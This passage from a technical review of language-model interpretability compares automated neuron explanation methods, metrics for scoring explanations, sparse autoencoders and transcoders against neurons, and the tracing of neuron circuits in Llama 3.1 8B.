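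This test is demanding and sometimes unfair. A neuron that responds equally to every year has the same activation on "2000" and "2023", so swapping those activations changes nothing even if "years" is a perfect explanation. Some pairs of prompts can avoid this problem by replacing the year with an unrelated word, such as "college". Bills and colleagues had also never claimed that their explanations describe a neuron's effects. And the neurons that followed the relevant words had an advantage, because Huang and colleagues selected them using activations on the test prompts.

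The comparison with random neurons holds whether or not these objections are right, since both groups were tested the same way. On most of these tasks, choosing which neurons to edit at random would have worked about as well as using the explanations.

### Explanations that need explaining

Some explanations are too vague to be clearly right or wrong. One describes a neuron as responding to "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate it. More than 30% of the 307,200 explanations contain the phrase "related to". Similar wording in "mentions of pizza and related food items" could refer to other Italian dishes, the ingredients of a pizza or both. Because the explanations are stored text, readers can't ask for clarification as they could with a person.

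Vague wording may even raise an explanation's score. GPT-4 has to make predictions from the explanation, and it can compensate for the vagueness by guessing sensibly what a phrase like "related food items" covers. Huang and colleagues suggest using a more formal medium, such as a programming language. The 2026 study of single weights used Python functions, which specify exactly which tokens they pick out.

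## Later explainers and how explanations are judged

A low explanation score can result from the neuron itself, the model that explains it or the model that predicts activations from the explanation. Later teams kept the basic steps of OpenAI's method but changed how they present a neuron to the explainer model, how many explanations it writes and what those explanations describe. Most of these changes raised scores, but it is less clear how much more accurate the explanations became, because some common scores hardly fall when an explanation is far too broad or too narrow.

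### Simpler prompts

OpenAI had shown GPT-4 each excerpt as a list of tokens and activations. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) tried four formats closer to ordinary text. The most successful showed the unaltered excerpt, then listed the tokens with the highest activations. It cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959.

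With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, this format raised the average score from 0.172 to 0.212. That average includes many neurons that the team picked because OpenAI's explanations of them had scored above 0.35. On randomly chosen neurons, the score rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 as the explainer, these random neurons scored about 0.12 in either format, so the simpler prompt helped GPT-3.5 about as much as replacing it with GPT-4.

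Five of the researchers also rated explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt each came from. The average rating rose from 3.5 to 4.3 for GPT-3.5 and stayed at about 4.4 for GPT-4. The clumsy format seems to have mainly hindered GPT-3.5, the weaker model.

### Choosing the best of 25 descriptions

In October 2024 the research lab Transluce released descriptions of all 458,752 MLP neurons in the chat model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, ran the model over chatbot conversations and web text and collected the excerpts that activated each neuron most. Their explainer also receives ordinary text, with the strongly activating tokens marked.

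Llama's gated neurons can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive activations, so Choi and colleagues describe the two separately. The two descriptions are often related. For example, one neuron's activations are most negative on text about the Pacific Northwest, such as mentions of Portland and Puget Sound, and most positive on phrases such as "east coast".

The most effective change was to write many descriptions and keep the best. For one neuron in the last layer, five descriptions scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The best was a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while the worst was about technical information and official documents. A single description would have scored 0.25 on average.

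Scoring so many descriptions requires a simulator (the model that predicts activations from a description) that uses little compute. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to output a number from 0 to 10 at each token. The ideal training data would pair real activations with accurate descriptions, but writing accurate descriptions by hand takes a lot of work. So they first trained a simulator on randomly chosen descriptions, used it to pick the best descriptions for 2,000 newly sampled neurons, and trained a second simulator on those.

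They improved the explainer in a similar way. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 50 descriptions for each sign of 2,000 neurons, and the team fine-tuned it to produce the best one directly. For the database, the fine-tuned explainer wrote 25 descriptions for each sign of every neuron, about 23 million in total, and the team used the simulator to choose among them. Writing and scoring these descriptions cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

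Each extra attempt tends to improve the score less. Choi and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o mini would need 150 attempts without fine-tuning to match what it achieves in 50 attempts with fine-tuning. Training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the chosen descriptions raised scores slightly further, so a good explainer does not have to be a large model.

To compare these descriptions with human ones, one of the researchers described 100 random neurons and could revise each description after seeing its score. On new excerpts, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. But the explainer had 25 attempts per neuron while the person had about three, and the simulator had been trained on descriptions from a similar explainer. When an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B Instruct predicted the activations instead, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.38 and the human ones 0.34.

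Some of that fall is expected because fine-tuning should make a simulator better at its task. A fine-tuned simulator may also learn links between wording and activations that no person would recognise, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge. The score of 0.61 is therefore poor evidence that Llama's neurons are easier to explain than GPT-2 XL's, for which OpenAI's average score was about 0.15. The two projects also used different texts.

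The scores come from the 20 excerpts with the highest activations and five random ones, so they mostly reflect a neuron's strongest activations. Choi and colleagues found that neurons with a large influence on a particular output sometimes activate more weakly than in the top excerpts, which matters for circuit studies that label neurons with Transluce's descriptions.

### Describing what a neuron does to the output

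Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, wanted descriptions that also cover a unit's effect on the output. In their example, a unit is active on text about business and competition, and amplifying it brings the theme of war into the output. Only the two facts together suggest that the unit promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

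They tried two ways of describing a unit's effect. The first multiplies the unit's output vector by the unembedding and has a language model summarise the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The second runs the model on 32 short random texts with the unit set to a high value, and summarises the tokens whose logits change most. The second method takes more computation but includes effects that pass through later layers. Both take much less computation than searching a large body of text for strong activations.

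Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each description on inputs and on outputs. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the description passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, they generated text while amplifying the unit and while amplifying each of two random units. A judge model then picked the text that best matched the description, which it would get right a third of the time by guessing. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed, for 2,560 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

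| Basis of the description | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Text with the highest activations | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| The same, with the best of many descriptions (Choi and colleagues) | 89.8 | 39.0 |
| Tokens that the output vector favours | 71.2 | 45.8 |
| Tokens whose logits change | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| Activating text and both kinds of output, joined | 84.9 | 44.6 |

Transluce's descriptions did best on the input test but only slightly better than guessing on the output test. Descriptions based on outputs did five to nine points better there but still failed more than half the time. This may be partly because a single neuron changes the residual stream only a little and may barely affect the generated text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also call the output test fairly noisy, and did not distinguish concepts that a unit promotes from those it suppresses.

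Output-based methods can also describe units that no known text activates. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used such descriptions to write prompts meant to activate "dead" entries in sparse autoencoder dictionaries. The prompts activated 62% of the sampled entries for the residual stream, but only 9.1% of those for MLP layers.

### Several descriptions per neuron

Even the best single description of a neuron with several unrelated meanings will be incomplete or vague. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that writes five descriptions for each neuron. PRISM samples 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five groups by similarity and has a language model describe each group. For a neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic, the descriptions included quantities, indefinite articles and opinions.

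The method always makes five groups, so five descriptions do not by themselves show that a neuron has five meanings. Kopf and colleagues therefore measured how similar the descriptions were. Seven people labelled the same groups for eight units, and their results broadly matched the method's on which units were more varied.

To score a description, the team had a language model write ten texts that fit it and compared them with 1,000 random texts. The score, called AUC, is the probability that a fitting text activates the neuron more than a random one does, so an unrelated description should get about 0.5. On GPT-2 XL, the best of each neuron's five descriptions averaged 0.85, but the average over all five was 0.65, close to the 0.64 for OpenAI's single explanation.

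Taking the best of five descriptions raises the score even when none of them is related to the neuron. With ten texts that fit the description, chance moves the AUC of an unrelated description by about 0.09 in either direction. The best of five such descriptions would average about 0.61, or more if texts on one topic tend to produce similar activations. The result for GPT-2 XL is well above that, but the corresponding 0.71 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is less impressive.

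The average score over all five descriptions is the better test of whether a neuron has all the meanings listed. By that measure, PRISM's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons are about as good as OpenAI's. PRISM's could still be more informative, because five equally good descriptions of different things cover more of a neuron's behaviour than one.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of descriptions vary from neuron to neuron. A language model first lists everything a neuron's top passages might have in common. The system then splits this list into single conditions, such as a certain use of a preposition, and groups similar ones. It rewrites one explanation per group for about five rounds, using the scores of earlier versions as feedback. It found around five groups per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B but only two or three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

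The rewriting raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every model and layer the team tested. In the last layer of Llama, for example, the average rose from 0.364 to 0.411. The baseline was the same system without rewriting, using the same groups. The comparison is therefore good evidence that feedback helps, but it does not measure the benefit of describing a neuron's meanings separately.

### Scores that reward explanations that are too broad or too narrow

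These gains are hard to compare because the teams measured them differently. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) brings 19 earlier evaluations into one framework. Each evaluation scores an explanation using a metric that compares the neuron's activations on a set of inputs with labels for whether each input fits the explanation.

They illustrate the problem with a neuron that responds to pets. The inputs are six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat. The table gives recall, precision and intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pictures that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

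| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because all three activating pictures show animals. Checking an explanation only against a neuron's top passages also measures recall, so people who do this tend to accept explanations that are too broad. The only cat activates the neuron, so "cat" has perfect precision even though it misses both dogs. Only IoU ranks "pet" above the others.

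Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests of 18 metrics. In one, they removed a random half of a neuron's correct labels to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. In the other, they added wrong labels at random until the number of labels doubled, to imitate an explanation that is too broad. A reliable metric's score should fall in both tests. The table gives the percentage of neurons for which the score fell, averaged over image and language models.

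| Metric | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 |
| AUC, as in PRISM | 52.8 | 100.0 |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8 | 99.3 |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8 | 60.3 |
| Correlation on random inputs | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 |

Most failures occur because neurons are rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 of 100,000 inputs, and someone correctly labels those 10 as active but also labels 10 others. Precision, the share of labeled inputs on which the neuron is active, falls from 100% to 50%. But accuracy, the share of all inputs where label and activation agree, falls only from 100% to 99.99%.

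Adding top-activating inputs to the sample causes a similar problem. Oikarinen and colleagues computed the correlation on 25 strongly activating inputs and 25 random ones. A random sample this small seldom includes a wrong label, and they think this is why Huang and colleagues found so many errors in OpenAI's best-scoring explanations.

Another test used units with known meanings, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, where a good metric should score the right explanations above the wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives nearly 0, correlation on random inputs scored highest, at 0.88. Correlation on a mix of top-activating and random inputs scored 0.66, slightly below recall.

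These results bear on the gains reported for the newer explainers. Transluce's score uses four times as many top excerpts as random ones, so it probably favours broad descriptions too. PRISM's AUC has the opposite bias, which may partly explain why its best descriptions scored higher when Kopf and colleagues sorted the excerpts into more, and therefore narrower, groups.

The input test that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used can pass descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. For example, a neuron that responds only to "Wednesday" might be described as "days of the week". If one of the five fitting sentences contains "Wednesday" and produces an activation of 10, and the other four produce none, the average is 2. The description passes because this is higher than the average of 0 on the neutral sentences. The description "Wednesday" would also pass for a neuron that responds to all days. Many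 descriptions could therefore be inaccurate even with a pass rate of 90%.

Using only random text would avoid the bias, but it would take much more computation. If a neuron is active in one excerpt in a thousand, finding 20 such excerpts means sampling about 20,000 at random, compared with the 25 that Choi and colleagues used, and the simulator would have to process all of them for every candidate description. The F1 score that Huang and colleagues used takes less computation. It passed both tests, but it requires a cut-off above which the neuron counts as active. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect this is why it did somewhat worse than correlation on the units with known meanings, since one cut-off rarely suits every neuron.

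## Learned dictionaries compared with neurons

A neuron can respond to several different things, and a better explanation doesn't change that. From 2023, many researchers therefore looked for directions in a layer's activations that each have one meaning, instead of trying to explain individual neurons. They assumed that superposition hides such features from anyone who studies neurons one at a time. Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of directions from unlabeled activations.

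### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder receives the vector $x$ of a layer's activations at one token. Its encoder computes how strongly each dictionary feature is present, and its decoder tries to rebuild $x$ by adding up the features' directions. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards Monosemanticity*, this comes to

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

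Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, the matching entry of $f$ is its activation, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned constants. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

over billions of activation vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty that singled out the sentiment neuron, applied here to activations instead of a classifier's weights, so that only a few features are active at each token. The directions all have length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

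Suppose that a layer has two neurons and the model represents three features. French text gives the neurons activations of (3, 0), computer code gives (0, 4) and DNA sequences give (3, 4). Both neurons are polysemantic, since each responds to DNA and to something else. A dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) can separate the three features if $b_d$ is 0 and the encoder computes

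$$f_1 = \text{ReLU}\big(x_1 - \tfrac{3}{4}x_2\big), \quad f_2 = \text{ReLU}\big(x_2 - \tfrac{4}{3}x_1\big), \quad f_3 = \text{ReLU}\big(\tfrac{5}{3}x_1 + \tfrac{5}{4}x_2 - 5\big)$$

| Text | Neurons | Dictionary features | Rebuilt activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 3, 0 | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Code | 0, 4 | 0, 4, 0 | 0, 4 |
| DNA | 3, 4 | 0, 0, 5 | 3, 4 |

A dictionary with only the first two directions could also rebuild the DNA activations exactly, but the penalty would be 7λ instead of 5λ, and DNA would have no feature of its own. This is why the dictionary is usually larger than the layer. The method separates features only if they seldom occur together. French text with code in it, for example, would also produce (3, 4), and the autoencoder would encode it as DNA.

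### A one-layer transformer with 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. They had first tried to train models whose neurons each had a single meaning. But even models in which usually only one neuron was active at a time had polysemantic neurons, because responding to more than one feature can lower the loss. Suppose that four equally common features each call for a different next token, and that the model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is only ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

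The team trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. One of its features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5. The neuron that correlates most with this feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Someone who examined only neurons would have missed the feature, because only one neuron had any Arabic in its top 20 passages, and it had just one such passage.

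Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored each unit out of 14, based on samples from its whole range of activations and on which next tokens it promoted. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which means that he could not form a hypothesis about the typical neuron. Using written explanations, Anthropic's Claude also predicted activations significantly better for features than for neurons. When Claude used the explanations to tell a token that the unit promotes from a random one, it was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

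The neurons are the right baseline because they and the dictionary describe the same activations. One person on the team did all the human ratings, but a difference of 12 points is too large to be explained by his taste. The team also left out 292 extremely rare features, almost none of which had a clear meaning, but these were only 7% of the dictionary's live features.

The comparison favours the dictionary in two ways. The dictionary has eight times as many units, so each feature has less to cover. On random text, features were inactive at 88% of tokens and neurons at only 54%, and a unit that is active on nearly half of all tokens is hard to summarise in a sentence. The model is also tiny, so each of its 512 neurons may have to combine more meanings than a neuron in a larger model.

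### Baselines from other parts of the model

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used OpenAI's explanation score, with GPT-4 writing the explanations and GPT-3.5 predicting the activations. Their dictionary features scored far higher than the "default basis" in early layers of Pythia-70M, but only slightly higher in the last layer. This main result provides little evidence about neurons, because they trained these dictionaries on the residual stream and the default basis consisted of the stream's coordinates. The architecture gives those coordinates no special meaning, and Cunningham and colleagues found them no more interpretable than random directions.

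The same paper reports mixed success on MLP layers, where many dictionary features were again easier to interpret than neurons, but many others never became active. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active often enough to score, which leaves fewer usable features than neurons.

An earlier post from the same project, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* (2023), provides a fairer test. It compares the 2,048 neurons of one Pythia-70M MLP layer with a dictionary of 2,048 features, so the dictionary had no advantage in size. The features still scored higher. Their learned threshold, which removes weak activations, could have explained this result by itself, but they also scored higher on the combined score without it. Adding a similar threshold to random directions did not noticeably help. The features' directions themselves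 seem to be better units than the neurons, at least in this layer and by this score.

The post also includes a warning that an explanation can score well without predicting any variation within a passage. In the residual stream, dictionary features score higher than the coordinates on top passages and on random passages, but not on the two combined. Some coordinates stay high throughout certain passages, such as those full of numbers. An explanation like "numeric values" then predicts which passages are high, and that is enough for a good combined correlation.

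In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they held that feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge.

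Templeton and colleagues compared their features with MLP neurons from earlier in the model, because the stream's coordinates would again have been a weak baseline. Claude 3 Opus explained 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and its explanations predicted the features' activations significantly better than the neurons'. They also checked whether the features merely duplicated individual neurons. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. The sum of four independent, equally variable neurons would have a correlation of 0.5 with each, so most of these features are probably not sums of a few neurons either.

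This baseline is better than Cunningham and colleagues' main one because it uses real neurons, but the features and neurons still describe different things. The features describe the residual stream, which collects the output of every earlier attention and MLP layer, while each neuron belongs to one MLP. The features may have been clearer partly because the residual stream halfway through a model holds clearer information. The result is still useful for someone deciding which units to read, but the one-layer study is a stronger test of whether a dictionary describes an MLP better than the MLP's own neurons do.

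### What the dictionary leaves out

The neurons of an MLP account for its output exactly, because the output is the sum of their contributions. A dictionary only approximates the activations. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream after layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, which is like choosing among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

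Bricken and colleagues measured the gap by its effect on prediction. Replacing the MLP's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction raised the model's loss by 21% as much as deleting the MLP did, which they describe as recovering 79% of the MLP's contribution. Their largest dictionary, with 32 times as many features, recovered 94.5%. The team could reach similar percentages by training a new transformer with a small MLP, so these results are less impressive than they sound. Part of an MLP's contribution is apparently easy to replace, but capturing the rest may require many more features.

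Researchers who trace circuits through dictionary features often add back the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows a method by Marks and colleagues that replaces the residual stream $x$ with its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ plus an error term, $e = x - \hat{x}$. The researchers compute $e$ once from the original input and hold it fixed, so the model's output on that input does not change, but the circuit then contains a vector that nobody has interpreted.

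Larger dictionaries leave out less, but they still miss some rare concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They estimate that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active features, and about 65% of the features in their largest dictionary were dead. They point out that a concept without its own feature may still be represented by a combination of features, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" for New York City.

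### Features that change with the size of the dictionary

Dictionary features split as the dictionary grows, whereas one would hope to find the model's true units unchanged in every sufficiently large dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in their dictionary of 512 features. Their dictionary of 4,096 had three base64 features, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. A San Francisco feature in Claude 3 Sonnet's smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest.

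Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this systematically by moving features between dictionaries, mostly for one layer of GPT-2 small. They added each feature from a 1,536-feature dictionary to a 768-feature one and measured the reconstruction error. Features unlike any in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error, so the smaller dictionary lacked some information. Features close to an existing one tended to increase the error, because the reconstruction then included the same information twice.

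Some features in the larger dictionaries each resembled several features in the smaller ones. To see whether they were combinations of simpler features, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions. It broke down a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If these parts are more basic, the Einstein feature is not a smallest unit, and a larger dictionary can contain features that are less basic than those in a smaller one.

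The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose that a model represents colour and shape separately, and a picture of a blue square activates "blue" and "square" at 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. If the two directions are perpendicular, a single "blue square" feature can represent both with an activation of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. With three colours and three shapes, a large enough dictionary will therefore tend to learn nine combinations instead of six basic features, even if the model never treats the combinations as units.

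The sparsity penalty can also leave gaps in a general feature, a problem Chanin and colleagues (2024) called absorption. Say a dictionary has one feature for words beginning with "s" and another for the word "short". If the "short" feature also includes the direction for beginning with "s", the "s" feature can stay inactive on "short", which lowers the penalty. Someone using the "s" feature to find words beginning with "s" will then miss "short" without warning. Bricken and colleagues saw a similar gap in their Arabic feature, which was inactive on the Arabic prefix "al-" while another Arabic feature was active.

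They nevertheless regard splitting as mostly harmless. They think a small dictionary coarsely summarizes the same structure that a large one shows in detail, so the exact number of features matters less than one might expect. They also argue that some combinations are real. If a model had separate features for "the" and for physics, their effects on the logits could only add up. A dedicated feature for "the" in physics could make words such as "Lagrangian" more likely than the two separate effects would together. This argument gives a reason why a model might represent such a combination, but an autoencoder would learn many combinations whether or not the model represents them. One would have to test their effects on the output to tell the useful ones from those that only reduce the sparsity penalty.

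Leask and colleagues still recommend using dictionaries, but suggest trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This is sensible advice for someone who wants a practical tool, though following it means giving up the hope that a dictionary will list everything a model represents.

### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model explained 100 features from each dictionary, then used each explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in passages were those where the feature was active. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, but differed more clearly in the smallest models.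 Scores were near chance when the researchers gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so the test can detect the absence of structure.

A network with random weights still receives the same vector each time a word appears, so a dictionary can find features for single words. An explanation such as "responds to the word 'file'" is then correct and easy to score. Heap and colleagues found that features of random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features responded to more varied tokens in later layers, as expected if they had become more abstract. The explanation scores did not reflect this difference.

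Bricken and colleagues had seen the same effect when they shuffled their transformer's weights. The median automated score for predicting activations was higher for the shuffled network than the trained one. A dictionary feature can thus outscore a neuron partly because it is narrower, which weakens comparisons that use this score alone.

Bricken and colleagues' other tests are more convincing. Human ratings favoured the trained network's features. On the test of which tokens a unit promotes, the median score was 74% for those features, 53% for neurons and 50% for the shuffled network's features. The autoencoder is not trained on how the rest of the model uses the activations, so it cannot have learned to do well on this test directly. They also trained a second transformer from a different random start. The typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the second model,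 compared with 0.46 for neurons. This is their main reason for thinking that the features are more than a by-product of the method, although both models had the same architecture and training data.

### Neurons, probes and transcoders on practical tasks

The transcoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that imitates an MLP instead of describing its activations. It receives the MLP's input and predicts its output, using a few active features from a large dictionary. Each feature therefore has a direction it reads and a direction it writes, much like a neuron. Researchers can replace the MLP with its transcoder and trace how one feature influences another through the model, which is why recent circuit studies often use transcoders.

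Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, asked what transcoders add to the neurons a model already has. Their baseline treats the positive and negative activations of ordinary gated neurons as separate units and keeps only the strongest activations at each token, typically about 50. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had earlier found neurons worse than transcoders both at reproducing the MLP's output and at preserving the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result until they trained one linear correction to the pruned neurons' output. The neurons then preserved the predictions better than the transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence, but still reproduced the MLP's output less accurately.

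They infer that some of what transcoders capture does not matter to the model's behaviour. That may be right, but the test was uneven. They trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence, whereas researchers usually train transcoders only to reproduce the MLP's output. The proper comparison would be a transcoder with the same kind of correction.

For classification, a dictionary often adds little. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who found that sparse autoencoders did not beat ordinary logistic regression on 113 tasks. In their own comparison of neurons with eight transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, the neurons did at least as well in every model. Arora and colleagues report that, at equal sparsity, MLP neurons match sparse autoencoders for tracing circuits.

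Transcoders did clearly better than neurons on specific two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best transcoder feature and the best neuron for each of 1,500 phrases, then looked at the passage that activated each one most. The feature was active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none. Yet the neurons had separated the test examples almost perfectly, with an average AUC of 0.988. Like the "social security" neurons in Pythia, they responded to the phrase but more strongly to other things. A classifier built on such a neuron may work well on a benchmark but produce false positives on ordinary text.

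How clear a neuron's meaning looks also depends on which activations one examines. One test measured how easily passages that activate a unit can be told from other passages. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the test used only the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when it sampled from the whole range. This helps to explain the low ratings in the one-layer study, where Jermyn deliberately included weak activations.

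Many transcoder features were close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a "neuron feature" if its reading and writing directions both nearly match those of one neuron. In many models, neuron features accounted for more than half of all feature activations in late layers. A typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the same contexts, so it was in effect a copy of the neuron without many of the weaker activations.

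The figure of one half is a share of activations, so it need not conflict with earlier findings based on counting features. When Neel Nanda replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model, only 4% of the features were well explained by a single neuron, and 92% were spread over more than ten. Neuron features are active more than ten times as often as other features, and they are much rarer in early layers. A random sample of features from a dictionary can therefore include few neuron features even when they account for many of the activations.

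Shabalin and Piotrowski go further and claim that only neuron features recur when one trains a transcoder again from a different random start. Their own counts support a weaker claim:

| Features in the transcoder | Recurred in another run | Neuron features among these |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |

More than 90% of the neuron features recurred in the smallest and largest transcoders, compared with about 9% of the other features in the smallest and 1% in the largest. But over half of the features that recurred in the largest transcoder were not neuron features, so the dictionary also contained stable features that no single neuron shows.

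Many of the remaining features are interpretable concepts, such as the two-word phrases, but it is harder to say how the MLP produces them. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore changed the training so that each feature became a combination of a few neurons, and report that this made reconstruction only slightly worse. Such a dictionary could represent a phrase that no single neuron detects, while still showing which neurons detect it together.

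## Circuits traced through neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

Most researchers who trace circuits in language models build them from dictionary features because they expect a circuit of neurons to be too large to study. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of dictionary features, and don't require training a dictionary. They argue that neurons did badly in earlier comparisons because researchers had measured the wrong coordinates and used a noisy method to pick the important ones.

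The entries of the MLP's output vector were the wrong coordinates for tracing circuits. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP has 14,336 neurons and an output with 4,096 entries. Of the two, only the neurons form a privileged basis. A single neuron that detects plural subjects may change nearly all 4,096 entries a little, so a circuit made of output entries could need thousands of them to capture that neuron's contribution.

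### Faithfulness and completeness

To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues fix every unit outside it at its average activation and run the model. They then measure $m$, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. They compare four versions of the model: the whole model $M$, the circuit $C$ alone, everything except the circuit ($\overline{C}$), and a version with all units at their averages ($\varnothing$). Two scores summarise the result:

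$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over test sentences. Suppose that $m$ is 5 for the whole model and 1 with all units at their averages. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6 / 4, or 0.9. If the rest of the model without the circuit gives 1.2, completeness is 0.2 / 4, or 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0.

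Completeness detects the kind of redundancy that complicated the work on sentiment and hallucination neurons. If neurons outside the circuit can also produce the right answer, the circuit may still have a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness will be far above 0.

Both scores cover only the kind of unit under study. In a test of MLP neurons, the attention layers keep working, so a faithful circuit of 200 neurons shows only that the model can do the task with the other MLP neurons held at their averages, and does not fully explain how the model does it.

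### Scoring neurons with one backward pass

Circuit tracing treats each MLP neuron at each token position as a separate unit. Ablating these units one at a time would take too long, so researchers estimate each unit's effect from gradients, which a single backward pass computes for every neuron.

The usual method, integrated gradients, is the one Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons. For agreement, the starting point is the neuron's activation $v'$ on a sentence with the other grammatical number, rather than 0:

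$$\text{IG} = (v - v')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\big(v' + \alpha(v - v')\big)\, d\alpha$$

Arora and colleagues approximated the integral with ten steps, which takes ten backward passes and can still be imprecise. They preferred a method called RelP, which they developed at the same time as Jafari and colleagues (2025), who named it. RelP uses one gradient from a simplified copy of the model:

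$$\text{RelP} = (v - v')\, \frac{\partial m_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial v}$$

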